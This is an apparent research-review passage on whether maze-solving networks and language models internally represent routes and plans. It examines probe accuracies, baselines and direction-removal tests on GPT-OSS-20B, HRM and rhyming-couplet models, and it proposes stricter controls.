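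The researchers also compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded maps. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 percent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87 percent on the real grid. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded one, so some of the model's mistakes may come from an inaccurate internal map. But some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and often two of them are equally good. The model's behaviour also fits the real grid better than the decoded one, so the probe must be missing information that the model uses.

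In preliminary tests, the researchers swapped activations between grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Swapping them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, even at the tokens where the probes worked. Swapping them at every layer changed it, but that is close to replacing the input. Neither result shows that the model uses the map the probes decode.

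### Plans and distances

To look for a plan, Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves from the same vectors. It predicts all ten moves at once, so it can't build a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier answers. They trained it on 3,000 trajectories and tested it on 300 others. The best version, with two layers, got these shares of plans right up to a given move:

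| Moves correct in a row | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | lower | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | lower | 0.006% |

The researchers conclude that the model encodes plans of several steps, and that reasoning makes its encoding of the next move more precise and its encoding of later moves less so. Random guessing among four moves is too weak a baseline, though the figures are far above it. On an open grid with the goal below and to the right, "down" and "right" are usually equally good, so someone who knew only the goal's direction could guess the model's first move about half the time. That is better than the 41.5 percent the probe got before reasoning, although the guess would do worse on grids with many walls.

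The longer sequences have a similar problem. Accuracy falls from 41.5 percent for one move to 7.3 percent for five, so each later move is right about 65 percent of the time, on average, when the earlier ones are. Agents on a grid often go straight for several cells, so a probe that repeated its first move might do about as well. A better baseline would be the same decoder trained only on the positions of the agent and the goal. If decoding from the activations did no better, the result would not be evidence that they contain a route.

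Arghal and colleagues varied the size of the decoder. They argue that a larger decoder should do better if the decoder were solving the grid itself, but four layers did no better overall than two. This isn't very convincing, because a larger decoder can also overfit 3,000 examples. Decoding from an untrained copy of GPT-OSS-20B would have been a more direct control.

The word "plan" is also slightly misleading here, because the model reasons from scratch before every move and can't carry a plan from one move to the next. The fifth move comes from the model's fifth run, and a probe on the first run can predict it simply because both runs concern the same grid and goal.

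The distance to the goal, measured along the shortest path, is also a fact that the model would have to compute. Probes estimated it with an average error of about three steps:

| | Error before | Error after | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 3.40 | 3.13 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 3.16 | 2.67 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

R² is the share of the variation in distance that a probe explains, so a probe that always guessed the average would score 0. The linear probe predicts distance about as well as the nonlinear one, which suggests that its poor result on cells came from the way it used coordinates. But a probe could estimate the path length fairly well from the Manhattan distance, and in an empty grid the two are identical. The researchers don't report how well the Manhattan distance alone would do, so we can't tell whether the model had accounted for the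 walls.

### Search written out in text

GPT-OSS-20B can plan in its written reasoning as well as in its activations. It can write out a path, reach a wall and try another. This search can take far more steps than the network has layers, and the model needs to compute only the next step at each token. Its success at mazes is therefore little evidence that it searches in its activations.

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested how much difference written reasoning makes. He gave multimodal models pictures of 100 mazes and asked for the shortest path, or for a statement that there was none. GPT-5.4 ran in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026:

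| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 15 |
| Low | 85 | 92 |
| Medium | 91 | 96 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved all eight empty or nearly empty grids but only seven of the other 92. It could evidently read the pictures but could rarely find a way around walls without writing first. This suggests that hidden planning contributed little to its 96 percent, at least on this task, where a single wrong move counts as a failure.

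Rodríguez Salgado concludes that all the models copy the picture into a text grid and then search it step by step. We can see this directly only in the Claude models, whose reasoning was visible. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the grid row by row, tried a path, ran into a wall and tried another. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is indirect and comes from the effect of the reasoning setting and the number of tokens it used, about 2,200 per solved maze at medium effort. Still, it would be odd for a model to need so much text if it had already computed the route internally.

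Also in April 2026, GPT-5.5 got only four of ten 20 by 20 mazes right, and in three of those four the correct answer was that no path existed. Only two of the six failures hit the token limit, although Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to searches too long for it. In three others, the model gave the correct path length but a path that didn't match the answer key. The key lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so some of these paths may have been valid.

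### Lists and character grids

Written reasoning also helped the smaller models in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, but its effect depended heavily on how the researchers presented the maze. They tested four models from 2025 on adjacency lists and on grids of text characters. These are the percentages of 50 mazes of 5 by 5 cells that each model solved without worked examples, as reported in 2026:

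| | List, path only | List, step by step | Character grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8 | 86 | 34 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0 | 78 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 74 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 30 | 32 |

Three of the four models did much better with lists when they reasoned step by step, and GPT-5-mini did about equally badly in both formats. The researchers take this as evidence against a robust spatial world model, since a model with a general map should cope with either format. They acknowledge that they tested only behaviour and that the models might have a map but fail to use it.

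An adjacency list is easier to search in text because the two cells of every connection are next to each other. In a character grid, a cell and the one below it are a whole row apart, and the model has to line up the columns itself. All four models score between 26 and 34 percent on the grids despite their very different results on the lists, which is a little suspicious. The scoring may lower the grid scores because it accepts only one stored path and these mazes can have loops. But the same scoring applies to both formats, so it can't easily explain why only the grid scores are so low.

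Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort solved 31 of 100 mazes from pictures, and 90 when Rodríguez Salgado replaced the pictures with correct text grids in April 2026. The sensitivity of the 2025 models may therefore be due more to their limited skill at reading grids than to the lack of a map. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could fit a probe while a model reads adjacency lists, then apply it to the same mazes drawn as grids. If the probe still recovered the connections but the model failed to find the path, the problem would be in using the map.

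## When decodable path information fails the causal test

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang used probes to read several facts about the path from a recurrent maze solver's activations. Removing the probes' directions affected the solver's navigation about as little as removing random ones. Neither Fang and Rajan nor Arghal and colleagues report removing a path probe's direction to see whether the network still navigated as well.

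### A solver that draws the whole path at once

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the network, HRM, in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. It has 27 million parameters. Its input is a 30 by 30 grid, with one token marking each cell as wall, free, start or goal. It outputs the same grid with the shortest path drawn in, marking every cell of the path at once. Wang and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 mazes from the Maze-Hard set, in which every shortest path is more than 110 steps long.

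HRM keeps two states, a low-level one (z_L) and a high-level one (z_H). Each holds a vector of 512 numbers for every cell. Two small transformers, f_L and f_H, update them repeatedly:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the embedded maze, which the model receives again at every low-level update. A segment has four low-level and two high-level updates, after which an output layer turns z_H into a label for each cell. The model can then run another segment from the same states, up to 16 in all. Both transformers have four layers, so a segment applies 24 layers and a full run applies 384.

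Rodrigues and Kang decoded the path after each segment in 300 mazes. They counted a path as valid if it joined the start to the goal without branching or entering a wall. At step 0, the end of the first segment, 24.7 percent of paths were valid. This rose to 88.7 percent after the first update and then levelled off near 93 percent.

Most of the route therefore appears within about 48 layers. A search that advanced one cell per layer from both ends would cover at most 96 cells in that time, too few for these paths. HRM presumably joins longer stretches, as in path merging, or identifies parts of the route from local cues such as short dead ends.

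Wang and colleagues looked at pictures of HRM's intermediate answers and thought it appeared to explore several paths at once, then eliminate the bad ones. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, also saw much of the final route after the first step, but they point out that such pictures are only observations. A corridor that appears in them and then disappears may have played no part in the choice of route.

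HRM's two levels may not matter much for performance. Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM with simpler networks, but only on Sudoku. A transformer that refined a single state over 16 steps solved 51.4 percent of 500 very hard puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while one that ran once solved at most 0.4 percent. On Maze-Hard, Wang and colleagues found that a one-pass transformer of HRM's size failed completely. Repeated updating helps, although it also gives a network many more layers of computation. The split into two states is mainly useful to experimenters, who can disturb one and leave the other alone.

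### What the probes could read

The probes had two kinds of target. Some concerned the model's whole current answer, such as whether its path was valid, and others concerned single cells. These are the accuracies of the linear probes on test data, in percent:

| Fact | z_H, step 0 | z_H, step 15 | z_L, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer exactly right | 85.7 | 77.5 | 75.8 |
| Path connects start and goal | 78.6 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
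| Path valid | 84.6 | 95.7 | 92.1 |
| Path valid and as short as possible | 83.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 |
| Cell on the shortest path | 98.2 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| Cell is a dead end | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| Cell within five steps of the goal | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| Cell is a wall | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Rodrigues and Kang also tried to use probes to predict how much the model's path overlapped with the true one and the ratio of the two paths' lengths. They give no scores for these probes because the overlap and the ratio were nearly the same in every maze.

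The study has no majority-guess baseline for mazes, but we can calculate one from its other results. The unmodified model drew a valid path in 92.4 percent of 1,000 mazes. Always answering "valid" would therefore be more accurate than the probe on z_L and only 3.3 points less accurate than the probe on z_H, a difference of six or seven mazes in a test set of 200. At step 0, always answering "invalid" would score about 75 percent. The probe on z_H makes 38 percent fewer errors than this guess at step 0, and 43 percent fewer than always answering "valid" at step 15. Most of the probe's apparent improvement between these steps comes from the model solving more mazes.

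The probe for exactly correct answers has the same problem. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, measured HRM's accuracy on Maze-Hard at 74.5 percent, so always predicting "correct" would be nearly as accurate as the probe, which scored 77.5 percent.

The probes identify path cells with almost 99 percent accuracy. Always answering "not on the path" would be right at most 88 percent of the time if the researchers sampled cells evenly, since more than 110 of the 900 cells are on the path. The result for z_H is expected, because the output layer takes a weighted sum of z_H for each label and training penalises wrong answers after every segment. If the model draws the path correctly, a linear probe on z_H has to be able to find it. The result for z_L is more interesting because the output layer doesn't read that state.

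Training also encourages the model to encode whether its answer is right, because HRM has a halting head that uses a weighted sum of z_H to estimate whether it can stop. Rodrigues and Kang switched early stopping off so that every maze ran for 16 segments. A direction that encodes correctness could therefore be used for halting in HRM and still have no effect on the path in their experiments.

### Removing one direction

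To remove a probe's direction, the researchers projected it out of the activations:

z ← z − (z · ŵ) ŵ

The vector ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. The dot product measures how far z extends in that direction, and the formula subtracts that component. For example, if ŵ is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The probe's weighted sum is then zero for every maze, so the probe can't distinguish between mazes.

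Removing the probe's direction might lower performance for reasons unrelated to the information the probe detects. Removing any direction gives the later layers a vector unlike those in training, which could do damage by itself. Removing random directions one at a time measures this general damage, because each removal also takes away one of the 512 dimensions but is unrelated to that information.

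It is a lenient control. A random direction carries on average only 1/512 of a vector's squared length, while a probe may choose one along which the vectors vary much more. Doing more damage than a random direction is therefore fairly weak evidence. Failing to do so is more telling, and that is what happened on both mazes and Sudoku. Larger changes to the states did have clear effects on the share of valid paths:

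| Change to HRM | Valid paths, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One probe direction removed | near zero |
| One random direction removed | near zero |
| z_L set to zero at every step | −8.5 |
| z_H set to zero at every step | −32.5 |
| z_L taken from another maze, at one step from step 4 on | −43 to −56 |
| z_H taken from another maze, at the last step | −26 |

Setting z_L to zero at a single step never lowered performance by more than 4.5 points, but replacing it with the state from another maze lowered performance by about ten times as much. HRM receives the maze again at every update, so it can probably rebuild a blank state, whereas a state from another maze contains false information. Terry similarly responded better to connections that researchers added than to those they removed. If a model can restore what was removed, a removal test may fail to detect information that the model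 normally uses.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_L carries the unfinished path. They may be right, but z_L also encodes every wall, so replacing it with z_L from another maze brings in that maze's walls as well as its route. A donor maze with the same walls but a different start and goal would separate the effects of walls and route. It would also help to know whether the new paths followed the donor's route, because the researchers report only how many paths became invalid. In Sudoku, replacing z_H moved the answer towards the donor puzzle.

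### Sparse features did no better

A probe direction might be the wrong unit to test, so the researchers also trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on HRM's states. In one test they set the 50 most strongly active features to zero, and in a control they did the same to 50 random features. Over 300 mazes, the share of valid paths fell by 2.99 percentage points for the top features and 3.35 for the random ones, a difference well within chance. They take this as a sign that the computation is spread across the state instead of concentrated in a few features.

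Copying errors from the SAE could instead account for most of both drops in HRM, because the researchers compared each edited run with the untouched model. For Terry, Spies and colleagues used a run on the unedited SAE copy as the baseline.

Several details fit this explanation. In one SAE with 2,048 features, 1,799 were active less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the researchers drew their random features from the whole list, usually only about six of the 50 would have been active more often than that, yet removing the random 50 did as much damage as removing the top 50. On Sudoku, removing 32 features lowered cell accuracy by about 12 points, while removing 64 lowered it by only about 4. In an HRM trained with a fuller gradient calculation, removing the top and random sets lowered accuracy by 29.64 and 29.63 points. It would be odd for two different sets of features to matter so equally,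 but a copying error shared by both runs would explain the match.

The SAE result is therefore weak evidence for distributed computation. It is also weak evidence that SAE features matter more than probe directions, because the researchers removed the probe directions without passing the state through an SAE.

### Why might removal have no effect?

The information may be a by-product. This is plausible for facts about the whole answer, since HRM can draw a path without recording whether it is valid. It can't fully explain the information about path cells in z_H, because the output layer needs to distinguish them from other cells. If the removed directions included one for path cells, the lack of effect from removing them shows a limit of the test.

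HRM may also hold the same information in more than one place. Copies could be in another direction, in the other state, or in the vectors of neighbouring cells, and the next update might restore whatever the researchers removed. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes how to remove copies in other directions by fitting a probe, removing its direction, fitting a new probe to what remains, and repeating. Doing this in HRM would show how many directions carry the path, but it wouldn't prevent the model from rebuilding that information.

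Or the probe may have found a direction that only correlates with the one the model uses. Suppose the information lies along a single direction u, and the probe's direction has a cosine similarity of c with it. After the projection, the share of the information that remains along u is

1 − c²

Removing a direction leaves 75 percent of the squared length of any direction whose cosine similarity to it is 0.5. When Rodrigues and Kang refitted probes for path cells in z_H on different mazes, the probes found fairly similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.77. For dead ends the average was 0.02, no closer than random directions would be. Removing one of these dead-end directions would probably have about the same effect as removing a random one.

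Finally, removing one direction out of 512 may be too small a change to have a clear effect. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find short paths in small binary trees and probed the tokens of the written answer for each node's depth and its distance from other nodes. When they removed the six probed directions at once from a 14-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell sharply.

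However, their probes worked only within the ten directions that carried about 90 percent of the variation in the activations. Removing six directions from such a small, high-variation space is bound to remove a lot of other information. As a stricter control, Dawes and colleagues removed the six directions with the most variation across the model's written reasoning, which reduced accuracy by about the same amount. The probe directions did have a larger effect on the model's output scores. Still, the experiment shows more clearly that the model needs this high-variation part of its activations than that it needs the tree's structure in particular.

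The method of removal also matters more when more directions are removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three removal methods. Random projections did more damage than repeated probe removal in two of three cases, but this didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise. When removing a probe's directions does no more damage than removing random ones, the removal method can therefore be partly responsible.

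The difference between the output layer's weights for "path" and "free" is a direction that HRM certainly uses, which makes it an unusually good check on the removal test. Removing it just before the output should ruin the drawn path. If it did, and removing the probe's direction at the same point still had no effect, the probe would have found the wrong direction. Removing the output direction one segment earlier would show how well HRM recovers from the damage. For now, decodable facts about the whole answer seem best explained as by-products that the model doesn't use, but the test is too weak to show whether the same is true of path cells.

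### Future words in rhyming couplets

Language models provide a similar case with better controls. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes to predict the word that would end the second. The probes used activations from the line break, before the models had written any of the second line.

As a negative control, they trained the same kind of probe on ordinary text, where later words are less constrained. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word much better, although it also came about eight tokens later. Future words are evidently not decodable everywhere. The signal at the line break grew with model size in all three families tested.

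Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples. In every other model the effect was close to zero, although several had a strong probe signal at the line break. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in nearly all of the larger models, so they were using the rhyme information at that word. The line-break probes may have detected a copy of the rhyme that the models never used.

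The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between models is too large for that to matter much. Replacing the activations at the last word with zeros, or with those from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced the new rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads accounted for about 90 percent of the effect at the line break, while random sets of heads accounted for none of it.

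Even the positive result concerns something closer to a maze's target than to its route. The first line already gives the rhyme, and the intervention changed the sound at the end of the second line. This change doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B had selected a particular final word, let alone the words before it.

### Testing a path claim in order

The same sequence of tests would suit a path probe on a text-maze transformer, starting with the one that takes the least work. As suggested earlier for jirpy, the baseline should be a probe given only the two ends of the path and their neighbours. Many probes that appear to find a plan would probably do no better than this baseline.

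The ADJLIST_END token provides a baseline for path probes. At that point the model has read every connection but neither the origin nor the target, so it can't have computed the route. A path probe trained there can learn only general patterns, such as which cells lie on many routes. A probe trained after the origin and target has to do clearly better than this baseline to be evidence that the model represents the specific route. Controls with shuffled labels and an untrained network would cover the other ways a probe can succeed without using anything the model learned.

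Removing the probe's directions is worthwhile only after that. Researchers should measure the damage by the model's choices at forks and compare it with the damage from removing random directions, preferably ones that carry as much of the variation in the activations. They should also fit a new probe after the removal, because the test is inconclusive if a probe can still find the path information. If the information is gone from every place the model could read it and the choices at forks don't change, the model wasn't using it.

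Removing information can show at most that the model needs it. Activation patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). For a path, the test is whether researchers can make the model take a different route that they choose. The edits to Terry's connections changed the route by changing the map, so they don't isolate a stored path. Fang and Rajan's tree-maze agent has route tags, but nobody has moved a tag to another branch.

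A maze with two equally short routes would make a cleaner test. The order of the adjacency list might affect which route a model takes. Researchers could look for two orderings of the same maze that lead to different routes, then copy the PATH_START vector from one run into the other. Both runs have the same connections, origin and target, so something else in the vector would have to cause any switch of route. The two routes should share their first few cells and separate only at a later fork. If the copied vector still changed the turn at that fork, it would have carried information about a step well beyond the next one.
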